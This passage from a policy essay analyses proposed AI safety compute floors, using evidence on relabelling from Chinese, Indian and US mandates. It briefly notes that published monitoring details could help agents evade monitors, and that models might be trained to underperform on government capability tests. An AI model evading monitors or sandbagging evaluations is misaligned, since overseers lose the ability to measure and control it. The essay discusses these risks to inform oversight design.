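Some of this was relabelling. Chinese firms record research under administrative expenses, together with office equipment and business travel. If firms relabel travel costs as research to reach the threshold, their other administrative expenses should drop there, and they did. At large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research they had to report. At their own thresholds, the drop was 1.4 percent of sales for small firms and 1.3 percent for medium-sized firms. No group showed a drop at a threshold that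 applied only to other groups. The economists found no sign that firms misreported their sales, which the tax office could check against their customers' invoices.

The drop might also have occurred because firms really cut their overheads or began to count research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each firm chooses how much research to do and how much to fake. They estimate that participating firms relabelled an average of 24.2 percent of the research they reported. The figure ranged from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile to 42 percent at the ninetieth, and firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. Real research also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median participating firm.

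The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported research, including what firms were already doing, so the relabelled share of the *increase* must be higher. If 24.2 percent is relabelled at the firm that reports 30 million yuan, the firm does 22.7 million of real research. If its real research rose by 16.4 percent, it was doing 19.5 million before. Its reported research then rose by 10.5 million, of which 7.3 million, or about 70 percent, is relabelled. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

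The table applies both figures to the running example, in which a company reports increasing its safety work from 5 units to 25. It uses an assumed spillover rate of 0.2.

| Relabelling | Units relabelled | Units really moved | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 24% of all reported safety work | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| 70% of the reported increase | 14 | 6 | 5 |

Of the three rules, China's most resembles an AI safety floor, because it depends on what a firm says its spending was for. An auditor can confirm that a company used a million chip-hours, just as a tax inspector can confirm that it bought plane tickets, but the purpose is much harder to establish.

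The Chinese rule was voluntary, however, and about half of the large firms that could have responded in 2011 did not. A mandate would have forced them to take part, including the firms with poor research opportunities, which have the strongest reason to relabel other spending as research. A floor on safety spending would also require a much larger increase than most Chinese firms made. In the model, a firm can overstate its research slightly at little risk, but the expected penalty rises steeply as the false share grows. A company that had to report five times as much safety work might therefore struggle to fake most of the increase.

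The study is also somewhat encouraging for regulators. Any firm can claim an ordinary research tax credit, so auditors must divide their attention among many firms. China's scheme let them concentrate on the firms that applied. In the study's simulations, an ordinary credit produces real research at much lower cost to the taxpayer than China's scheme if no firm relabels other spending as research, but at higher cost if firms relabel as much as they did in China. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, so a regulator could audit each of them closely.

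In the simulations, a more generous tax cut produces more real research but also a larger relabelled share. If penalties work the same way, raising the fine for missing a spending floor without improving the audits would increase both.

### India's 2 percent rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires larger firms to spend at least 2 percent of their profits, averaged over three years, on social responsibility. The requirement applies to any firm with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), or with sales or net worth above much higher limits. *Beyond disclosure*, a later study of the rule, puts the expected total at more than 3,000 companies and about $2 billion in spending.

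The government's long list of qualifying causes includes education, health, the environment and the arts. Money that a firm would have spent in the normal course of business doesn't count. A firm may spend less than required if it explains why, and the penalty for failing to explain is only 10,000 rupees (about $150) for the first day and 1,000 rupees for each further day.

Even so, *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) found that spending rose substantially among firms covered by the rule, mainly because more of them began spending. The paper compared firms above and below the limits before and after the rule took effect in the 2015 financial year. The earlier data are poor because disclosure was voluntary, and only 893 of 4,628 firms in the database reported a figure for 2014. Dharmapala and Khanna counted the missing figures as zero, so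 some of the apparent increase could be firms reporting what they had already been spending.

Better data exist for the 100 largest firms, which had to disclose their spending a year earlier. Those below 2 percent raised their spending, while those above it cut back towards the minimum, but total spending still rose. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether the cuts were just unusually generous firms returning to normal, and this didn't seem to explain them. They suggest that 2 percent may have become the accepted norm, or that giving may have improved a firm's reputation less once the law required it.

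A floor on AI safety spending could lead the companies that spend the most to cut back in the same way. Suppose one company spends 12 units on safety, another spends 2, and a regulator sets a floor of 8. If the first company doesn't change its plans, the floor adds 6 units to total spending. If it drops to 8, the floor adds only 2. A floor of 25 percent would be well above the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated for itself, so companies at that level would have no spending above the floor to cut. The risk is greater with a low floor, or with separate minimums for particular kinds of safety work, because some companies may already exceed them.

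The Indian study also offers evidence of a response between steering and relabelling. The fraction of covered firms that advertised appears to have fallen, perhaps because some had replaced advertisements with good works that also promoted the company. An auditor would find nothing false in such a firm's accounts, since the money did go to a new use, but the firm would have given up less than the rule intended. An AI company could similarly replace part of its ordinary product testing with safety evaluations that served the same purpose.

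Like a floor on AI safety spending, India's rule is compulsory, at least on paper, and lets firms choose the projects. But charitable spending uses few of the people and machines that a firm needs for its main business. An AI company that moved researchers and chips from capabilities to safety would give up more, so it would have more reason to resist.

### American health insurers

The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, required insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims from 2011. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Insurers can meet the minimum by lowering premiums, as the government wanted, or by paying out more in claims.

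Consider an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in claims.

| Response | Premiums | Claims | Refund | Left for running costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $100 | $72 | – | $28 |
| Cut premiums | $90 | $72 | – | $18 |
| Pay the refund | $100 | $72 | $8 | $20 |
| Let claims rise | $100 | $80 | – | $20 |

For an insurer below the minimum, cutting premiums is the worst choice if the number of customers stays the same. Letting claims rise costs it no more than paying the refund and saves it the trouble of bargaining with hospitals, since it would pay the whole cost of keeping claims down and get none of the benefit.

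*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013 to compare two groups of insurers. Those in the first group had averaged below the minimum in the five years before the rule. Those in the second already met it or, as non-profits, were exempt. In the individual market, the first group had been about 8 percentage points below the minimum. Its ratio rose by 7.3 points more than its earlier trend and the second group's experience would predict.

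Almost all of that rise came from claims, which went up by 4.8 percent in the first year and by more than 11 percent by the third. Premiums may have dipped at first, but by 2013 they showed no measurable effect. The changes were smaller and less certain for employers' policies, where fewer insurers were far from meeting the mandate.

Insurers seem to have cut their administrative spending, but by far less than claims rose, so relabelling can't account for much of the increase. They probably also had less opportunity to relabel than Chinese manufacturers, because most claims are bills from doctors and hospitals outside the company. By contrast, no outside party could confirm what a safety team used its compute for.

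Cicala and colleagues can't say whether customers were worse off, because higher claims could mean either that insurers paid hospitals more for the same treatment or that they covered more of the patient's costs. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. Other parts of the reform also took effect around 2011, and because the comparison shows only how the two groups of insurers diverged, it would miss any effect on the whole industry.

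A compute floor would weaken the incentive for efficiency in a similar way. If a safety team found a way to run its evaluations on half the chips, the company would have to find more safety work for the spare chips, which it could otherwise give to capabilities research. Its managers would therefore have little reason to look for such savings. The wasted chips would still stay out of capabilities research, but the reported compute would be a poor measure of how much safety research the company had done.

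### Can mandated work pay for itself?

Unlike the Indian and American rules, China's rewarded firms with lower taxes. Some economists think a mandate can pay for itself even without such a reward. Michael Porter, a Harvard specialist in business strategy, argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push firms to innovate, and that the innovations may repay the cost of complying. For example, a factory that has to reduce its waste may discover a process that uses less raw material.

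The weak form of the Porter hypothesis holds that regulation leads to more innovation. The strong form holds that firms gain enough from that innovation to be more profitable than they would have been without the regulation. In a 2013 review of two decades of research, Stefan Ambec and three co-authors found fairly clear evidence for the weak form and mixed evidence for the strong one.

Applied to a safety floor, the weak form would mean that companies invent new safety methods once they have to do the work. That is quite plausible, but it could be true whether or not the floor slows capabilities research. The strong form is about profit, which is related to spillovers but not the same. A company might recover the whole cost of a floor because customers trust its products more, even if its capabilities research slowed.

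India's rule offers a rough test of the strong form. In August 2010, news broke that the government planned to make the 2 percent compulsory. Dharmapala and Khanna compared the share prices of firms with profits just above the 50-million-rupee limit with those of firms just below it. From three trading days before the news to three after it, the firms the rule would cover lost between 2.6 and 3.3 percent of their value relative to the others. Giving away 2 percent of profits every year should cost a firm about 2 percent of its value if it gets nothing in return, and less if the spending attracts customers or goodwill. The estimates suggest that investors expected the spending to bring almost no return and to add some cost for committees and paperwork. They are only marginally significant, though, and the loss was concentrated among firms that didn't advertise.

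Charity is a hard case for the strong form, since a firm has little reason to expect a return from it. But there is a more general objection. If extra safety work paid for itself, companies would already be doing it. We can make this precise for spillovers. Let *v* be what a unit of capabilities work is worth to the company, *r* the spillover rate, and *b* every other benefit the company gets from a unit of safety work, such as fewer scandals. Without a floor, a company that wants to maximise its value will move compute between the two uses until the last unit is worth the same in either:

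*r* × *v* + *b* = *v*, so *r* = 1 − *b*/*v*

If a unit of capabilities work is worth 10 and the other benefits of safety work are worth 4, the spillover rate on the last unit of voluntary safety work is 0.6. Any unit the floor adds must be worth less to the company than the capabilities work it replaces, or the company would have done it already. As long as *b* isn't negative, the spillover rate on added units must therefore be below 1. This limits the damage steering can do. A company can choose the most useful projects left, but it should already have done any that help capabilities more than capabilities research does.

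The argument is stronger when a company's leaders care about safety for its own sake. In Dharmapala and Khanna's model of corporate giving, an owner with 60 percent of the shares pays only 60 cents of each dollar the firm gives away but gets all of the satisfaction, so the firm gives more than is profitable. An AI company with such leaders will already be doing more safety work than is profitable, and further work will return even less.

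The argument depends on companies knowing what safety work will bring them, caring about the long run, and keeping the benefits to themselves, and each of these assumptions can be false.

The calculation above counts only the spillover to the company that does the research, but its rivals share many of the benefits, and their gains also affect the pace of the whole field. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's own research raises its productivity by 9 percent. They also cite studies in which doubling research at all firms raises each firm's productivity by about 20 percent through what the firms learn from one another. Capabilities research spreads to rivals too, so counting their gains changes the spillover rate only if safety research spreads more.

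The spillover rate is probably higher for the industry than for a single company, because companies publish safety methods that they might keep secret if the purpose were commercial. Suppose there are five companies, and a unit of capabilities work is worth 1 to the company that does it and 0.1 to each of the other four, for a total of 1.4. A published safety method is worth 0.3 to each of the five, for a total of 1.5. The spillover rate is 0.3 for the company, so it has no wish to do more safety work, but the rate for the industry is about 1.07 (1.5/1.4).

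Short horizons can have a similar effect. If a unit of safety work returns 1.5 units of capabilities work after three years, a manager who discounts the future by 20 percent a year will value that return at about 0.87 units and turn the work down. A spending floor would then make the company do work that eventually speeds up its capabilities research. One example could be the security work that might have prevented OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026. However, impatient managers also undervalue capabilities projects with distant benefits, so the rate can exceed 1 only if managers are more short-sighted about safety than about other research.

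Safety work may also harm the company that does it, making *b* negative, if it reveals a fault that delays a release or leads to a lawsuit. If this risk costs the company 5 per unit, it will refuse the work even at a spillover rate of 1.4. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice, because the research most likely to produce bad news, such as studies of hidden faults, usually does little for capabilities.

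Poor information is the most convincing exception, and the closest to what Porter had in mind. Before 2022, few companies knew how much more useful training on human feedback would make a language model, although it needed little compute. A floor in 2019 might have led several of them to find out sooner, with a spillover rate far above 1. A floor that pays for much unfamiliar research could turn up another such method, but the spillover would last only until the point when companies would have discovered the method without the floor.

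## The compute floors proposed in 2026, with spillovers counted

China's tax inspectors had to judge what a firm's research spending was really for. The AI compute floors proposed in 2026 are meant to avoid the need for that judgement. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggested requiring each company to devote a set share of its compute either to letting outside safety organisations run its models or to doing its own safety research and publishing all of it.

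A company could still use this compute for capabilities research, but it would gain little over its rivals, who could copy anything it published. Research by outsiders would also fit the company's own systems less well and be more likely to leak. Hubinger thought the rule would be easy to enforce, because companies and many of their employees know exactly where the compute goes, and employees could report a breach. He conceded that a company might pick poor outside groups or publish poor research, but argued that the rule would still make capabilities research more expensive and safety research cheaper. He didn't specify what percentage of compute companies should set aside.

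Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied with a proposal that would require companies to devote 60 percent of their compute to serving customers, 15 percent to published internal safety research, and 10 percent to published research by outsiders with access to the latest internal models. They could use the remaining 15 percent as they liked, presumably for capabilities. Companies now seem to use roughly 50 percent for capabilities, and he guessed that progress would fall to about half its present speed. He wasn't very worried about cheating, because he thought a company might manage to hide 1 percent of its compute but that this wouldn't be worth the risk, and that hiding 10 percent would be very hard.

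In August the AI Futures Project published a stricter version. From about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research or donations to safety nonprofits, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. The table compares the two plans with the present split in Gan's reference case.

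| Use of compute | Now | Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Safety research | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Capabilities research | 50% | 15% | 5% |

Both plans set a minimum amount of compute for serving customers as well as for safety, so a company can't protect its capabilities research by serving fewer customers. The AI Futures Project also allows for spillovers. It assumes, without offering evidence, that the 25 points of safety work help capabilities as much as 5 more points of capabilities work would, which is a spillover rate of 0.2.

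### How much of the pace would remain

Kokotajlo's guess makes it possible to put rough numbers on the effect. Suppose the pace of progress varies as capabilities effort raised to some power. If cutting effort from 50 to 15 halves the pace, the power must be about 0.58:

pace compared with today's split = (capabilities effort / 50)^0.58

This is close to the square root Gan uses, but it rests on one person's guess, so the results below only illustrate how spillovers change a floor's effect. The last column shows a small pilot that moves 5 points from capabilities to safety and leaves customers' share unchanged.

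| Spillover rate | Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | 5% pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 55% | 97% |
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 100% |

The table leaves out spillovers from safety work companies already do. Counting them would lower the AI Futures column by one point at a rate of 0.2 and by four at a rate of 1.

Spillovers matter most where little capabilities work remains. Both full plans put 25 points into safety, so at a spillover rate of 0.2, each adds 5 points of capabilities effort. In Kokotajlo's plan, this raises capabilities effort from 15 points to 20 and the pace by about 18 percent. In the stricter plan, it doubles the effort from 5 points to 10 and raises the pace by about 49 percent. In the pilot, spillovers account for only 1 point out of 46, too little to notice.

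With no safety floor, the customer minimum would also produce the 75 percent at the bottom of the AI Futures column if companies put the other 30 points into capabilities. So at the project's own rate, the safety floor accounts for the fall from 75 to 40 percent. A regulator interested only in delay would do better to give all 25 points to customers, which would leave 27 percent. The project similarly notes that its assumption amounts to a 90 percent customer minimum with no safety floor.

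Gan's 18-month scenario runs from automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts. The 70/25/5 split would delay its end by about 16 months without spillovers, 11 months at a spillover rate of 0.2, 7 months at 0.5 and 3 months at 1. This simple calculation ignores how AI systems speed up the research that improves them, which could change all four numbers a good deal.

There isn't much evidence for choosing a row. Christiano's guess of under 1 percent, for a field with 10 percent of its researchers on safety, implies a rate below about 0.16 by the formula above. Comparing it with his guess of 3 percent for the same number of extra capabilities researchers gives a limit closer to a third. Both guesses are based on the number of researchers, but a safety researcher who runs thousands of agents counts for far more toward a compute floor than one who needs few chips.

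### Other leaks in the same sum

With only 5 points left for capabilities, other leaks have large effects too. In the Chinese study, firms relabelled about 24 percent of the research they reported. A company that relabelled the same share of its 25 points of safety work would have 6 more points of capabilities research than its accounts showed. Its effort would be 5 + 6 + 0.2 × 19 = 14.8, and its pace about 50 percent instead of 40.

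Compute reserved for customers can also end up advancing the company's capabilities. The AI Futures Project notes that a company could sell computing time to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back, or could train on records of its customers' conversations. It suggests banning both. If enforcement failed and 5 percent of the customers' compute helped capabilities, that would be 3.5 points, most of what the company may openly use for capabilities. Allocation rules also don't restrict the revenue from customers.

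These numbers may be less discouraging to anyone who mainly wants safety research to get ahead of capabilities. A participant in the discussion of Hubinger's idea proposed judging any rule by how much it multiplies the speed of capabilities research (*c*) and the speed of safety research (*s*). If, at today's speeds, dangerous AI would arrive in *x* years and a way of making it safe would arrive in *y* years, the rule succeeds when *x*/*c* is greater than *y*/*s*, or equivalently when *s*/*c* is greater than *y*/*x*.

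Raising safety compute from 5 points to 25 gives an *s* of about 2.5, if safety research responds to compute as capabilities research does. For the 70/25/5 split, *s*/*c* is then 9.5 without spillovers, 6.4 at a rate of 0.2 and 3.4 at a rate of 1. By this test, spillovers weaken the floor but never make it counterproductive. The weak point is the estimate of *s*, which might stay close to 1 if a company repeats old tests to fill its quota. In that case, the rule's only benefit would be extra time.

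### Publishing everything

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors would mostly check that the company had published its code and results, rather than police the boundary between safety and capabilities research. Publication would take away much of the reward for using safety compute on capabilities, because the company would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors.

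Publication does not remove the spillovers, and it may multiply them. The project's risk calculation assumes three frontier companies. At a spillover rate of 0.2, each company gets 5 points of capabilities effort from its own safety work. If half of what each of the other two publishes is new and usable, it gets 5 more points from them. Its total capabilities effort then rises from 10 to 15 points, and its pace from 40 to 50 percent. To cancel this increase, publication would have to discourage enough profitable work to halve the spillover rate to 0.1.

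Publication might well slow the industry. Suppose companies that could keep their results secret would steer until the rate reached 0.5. Each would then have an effort of 17.5, so publication with a rate of 0.2 would leave the pace a little lower, even with the sharing. The effect depends on how strongly companies would steer without publication, which nobody has measured at an AI company.

Foreign rivals make the trade worse for the United States. A Chinese company not subject to a compute floor could use the published findings while running a full capabilities programme. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It therefore counts leaving China less to copy as an advantage of a domestic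 slowdown. Publishing research would reduce that advantage. The project accepts this for capabilities research, which it would make public only under an international agreement, but adds that the loss is smaller if Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

Kokotajlo argued that American companies would stay ahead because 15 percent of their compute is still more than any Chinese company spends on capabilities. That argument is weaker for the stricter split. If a Chinese company spends half its compute on capabilities, an American company limited to 15 percent needs about 3.3 times as much compute in total to match it. At 5 percent it needs ten times as much, or five times if a spillover rate of 0.2 doubles its effort. The spillover helps only to the extent that the Chinese company can't use it too.

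Full publication could also make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project expects companies to keep their best production code out of any experiment they have to publish, which would push safety teams towards older or simpler systems. The project would therefore let companies withhold some code by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would see the full records and ensure that any capabilities progress was still made public.

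These exceptions would need to be wider than the example suggests. A published test soon becomes training material, as MLE-bench did, and a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help other people, and possibly the agents themselves, evade the monitors. Exceptions also allow steering again, in a new form. If a company may redact its architecture, it has most reason to choose projects whose results make sense only to someone who knows the architecture, because it could then publish everything the rule requires and still keep most of the benefit.

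Publication also gives a company no reason to do good safety research. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August reply, thezvi found a minimum for safety compute appealing but saw obvious problems in defining it. Publication lets everyone see a bad definition, but somebody still has to decide whether a company that publishes 25 points' worth of dull experiments has complied.

### Giving the compute to outsiders

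Letting outside researchers choose the projects solves part of this problem. They have no product to improve, so they have less reason to choose work on a better reward model over a study of hidden faults. They can also criticise and repeat the company's experiments, which Kokotajlo expected to add far more than the extra internal work. Spillovers would remain, because a nonprofit that invents a better way to supervise agents will publish it and every company will use it.

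How well this works depends on how much access outside researchers get. Hubinger's plan gives them capacity to run models, which is enough for many evaluations. Interpretability researchers also need the model's activations, and a company would worry about opening its newest system to dozens of organisations. If it offers only older models, the research will be less relevant to the systems that cause concern. Kokotajlo's plan requires access to the latest internal models, but this raises the risk that someone steals or misuses one.

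The amounts of compute are also very large for a small field. OpenAI's research compute will be worth about $19 billion in 2026, according to the projection mentioned earlier. If research takes 55 percent of the company's total compute, as in Gan's reference case, the 10 percent for outsiders would be worth roughly $3.5 billion a year at OpenAI alone. Outside groups could use that much only by running large numbers of AI agents. The groups would then be building the same general research tools as the companies and, under either plan, publishing them.

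A company that chooses which outsiders get compute can favour groups whose work it finds useful or harmless. A government office or an independent foundation could allocate it instead, much as public agencies award research grants, though it would need staff who can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### Auditors and an adjustable floor

The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with publication. Companies would keep their safety research private. Outside auditors would check that the compute went to safety and estimate how much each company could gain by building any capabilities insights into its best models. The regulator would then adjust the floor to the size of the spillover.

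The project doesn't say in which direction. If the aim is to hold the pace down, a higher spillover rate calls for a larger floor. With 70 points reserved for customers, 30 remain for research. If *F* of them go to safety, then:

capabilities effort = (30 − *F*) + *rF* = 30 − (1 − *r*)*F*

To keep effort at 10, the safety floor has to be 20/(1 − *r*). The floor rises from 25 points when *r* is 0.2 to all 30 when *r* is one-third, at which point the company has no capabilities research left to move. Above one-third, no safety floor can keep effort down to 10. When *r* is 0.5, even a company that spent all 30 points on safety would have an effort of 15 and move at about half of today's pace. The regulator would have to reserve more compute for customers instead.

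Under the project's main plan, however, a high spillover is a reason to keep the floor small. The floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise towards 25 percent only once the research was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. That caution makes sense if the results are public and help rivals abroad, or if the research isn't making anything safer. It makes less sense as a way to slow the companies under the rule, because moving another unit of compute from capabilities to safety still slows them as long as the spillover rate is below 1.

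Estimating the rate would be hard in either case. An auditor could measure each new method's compute-equivalent gain on small models, but this wouldn't show how soon the capabilities team would have found the method anyway. A method may also help only at a scale where it is too expensive to train both with and without it. Errors could have large effects. If an auditor reports 0.2 and the true rate is 0.4, a floor of 25 leaves an effort of 15 instead of the 10 the regulator expected.

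The AI Futures Project would also have the government measure the capabilities of frontier models directly, including unreleased ones, and change the allocations if progress was too fast. These measurements would capture progress from any source, but they couldn't show whether it came from spillovers, relabelled research or customers' data. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests to avoid a stricter rule. The project thinks auditors could expose this by training the models further on AI research tasks and by having AI systems search the companies' records for evidence of it.

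A 5 percent pilot would teach a regulator very little about the rate. By the formula above, raising the rate from 0 to 0.2 changes pace by about one percentage point, far too little to detect in a year's results. Companies that already spend about 5 percent on safety could comply by publishing work they were doing anyway. Even a well-measured rate might not hold at a larger scale, since a company can meet a small floor with its favourite projects. A pilot could, however, test the publication rule by tracking how often researchers ask for exceptions, how much production code disappears from their experiments, and whether anyone outside finds the results useful. The project recommends a pilot of 5 to 20 percent partly for this reason.

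Auditors would need a lot of access to do any of this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors inside the companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, would be enough to enforce a slowdown without years of work on new technology. They could probably find a hidden training run. They could also see whether the capabilities team had copied the safety team's code, which is better evidence of a spillover than any published paper, but they couldn't see what the capabilities team would have done without that code.

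### Capping research compute instead

A regulator could limit capabilities research directly and leave safety research out of the rule. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a yearly cap on the total compute each company may use for research and development, with a tax that rises steeply as the company approaches the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would stop companies from using the whole allowance on one model. One estimate, for one company in one year, puts final training runs at about a tenth of research compute, so a limit on those runs alone would miss most of the work that produces better algorithms.

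The plan counts any compute that the company controls and whose output benefits its research. Taken literally, this includes all safety work with a spillover, so the cap needs no boundary between safety and capabilities. But the company then has to divide the capped compute between them. Under a cap of 10 points, it would be tempted to spend all 10 on capabilities. Capabilities would then advance at 40 percent of today's pace, the same as under the AI Futures split at a spillover rate of 0.2, but without that split's 25 points of safety research. If the regulator exempts safety work, it again has to separate safety from capabilities, and the company can get round the cap by relabelling capabilities work as safety.

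A compromise would be to count safety work against the cap at its spillover rate. At a rate of 0.2, a company with a cap of 10 could do 5 points of capabilities work and 25 of safety work, or 8 and 10. It would have a reason to choose safety projects with low spillovers, because they would count less against its cap, whereas a plain floor rewards high spillovers. But the rule would need a believable rate for each type of project, and companies would dispute every rate.

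felipecalerof has another way to protect safety research, which is to raise the cap for companies that can show they are able to manage faster progress safely. This builds a spillover into the rule. If 2 points of safety work earn a company 5 more points of research compute, that work has a spillover rate of at least 2.5. Nobody should count this as a leak if the company's case is sound, because the cap exists to hold companies back until they are ready. If the case merely persuades the assessors, the rule will have sped up an unsafe company. The AI Futures Project has a similar long-term aim, a limit on the risk each company may create, and it warns that companies would press the assessors to report low numbers. This is also the option that most interests thezvi, who sees a safety minimum as a complement to it.

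Caps also have enforcement problems. A company could record research as customer service or split into several firms, each with its own allowance. felipecalerof suggests subtracting customer use from a company's total compute as a rough check. Progress could also continue through published papers and ideas that pass between companies, so company limits might not be enough without a limit for the whole field. Followers would also catch up, because such limits restrain only the leaders. These last two problems apply equally to floors, and compulsory publication makes both worse.

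The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting which models may do AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, safety researchers could still use the newest models. To prevent abuse of this exemption, the project would allow safety research only within the company's published allocation. The exemption would give safety teams better automated researchers than capabilities teams. It would also make a company more tempted to disguise capabilities work as safety work, since doing so would get it stronger agents as well as more compute.

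### Moving resources without slowing innovation

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose that the government identify the automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed one, incentives would move its chips and staff towards safety research, protection for society at large, or wider use of existing AI. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall, because safety has always been part of technological progress and people have a great deal to gain from existing models and from specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

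This is compatible with the calculations above, because their sense of innovation covers much more than the capabilities of the best models. A company that moved 25 points to new medical software would slow its frontier research but might still do more for its customers. They are unsure how much automation will speed up AI research, but point out that AI might still improve much faster than today under their plan. If automation raised the pace tenfold, a company held to 40 percent would still advance four times as fast as today. A spillover from safety work is mostly welcome to them, since they hope the work will let automated research continue.

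Their proposal is less useful to someone who wants a guaranteed delay, because it does nothing until a company crosses a threshold, and incentives may not move as much compute as a requirement would. They also suggest that a federal AI centre could fund compute for companies' alignment teams. If that money buys additional chips, it takes nothing from capabilities research, and any spillover speeds up progress. In the running example, 20 extra points of safety work at a spillover rate of 0.2 would raise capabilities effort from 50 to 54 and the pace of progress by 4 or 5 percent. Five times as much safety research may be worth that speedup.

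Fist and colleagues also oppose part of the publication remedy. They want companies to disclose much more about their research, including how they divide their compute, but would make only information about risk management compulsory. A regulator would then depend on companies volunteering the figures needed to estimate spillovers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter account of their ideas, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, especially if the government carries it out badly.

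### A law or an agreement

A binding floor would need a law, which looks hard to pass even after the elections of November 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies has a better chance of getting that many votes. It would especially help Hubinger's plan, which relies on employees to report false accounts.

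Companies could adopt a floor without waiting for Congress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, and they could also check compliance with a voluntary floor. But if rivals agree on how much capabilities research to do, they may break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect companies. A company acting alone avoids that risk, but it also defines safety work for itself, as OpenAI did with its 20 percent pledge.
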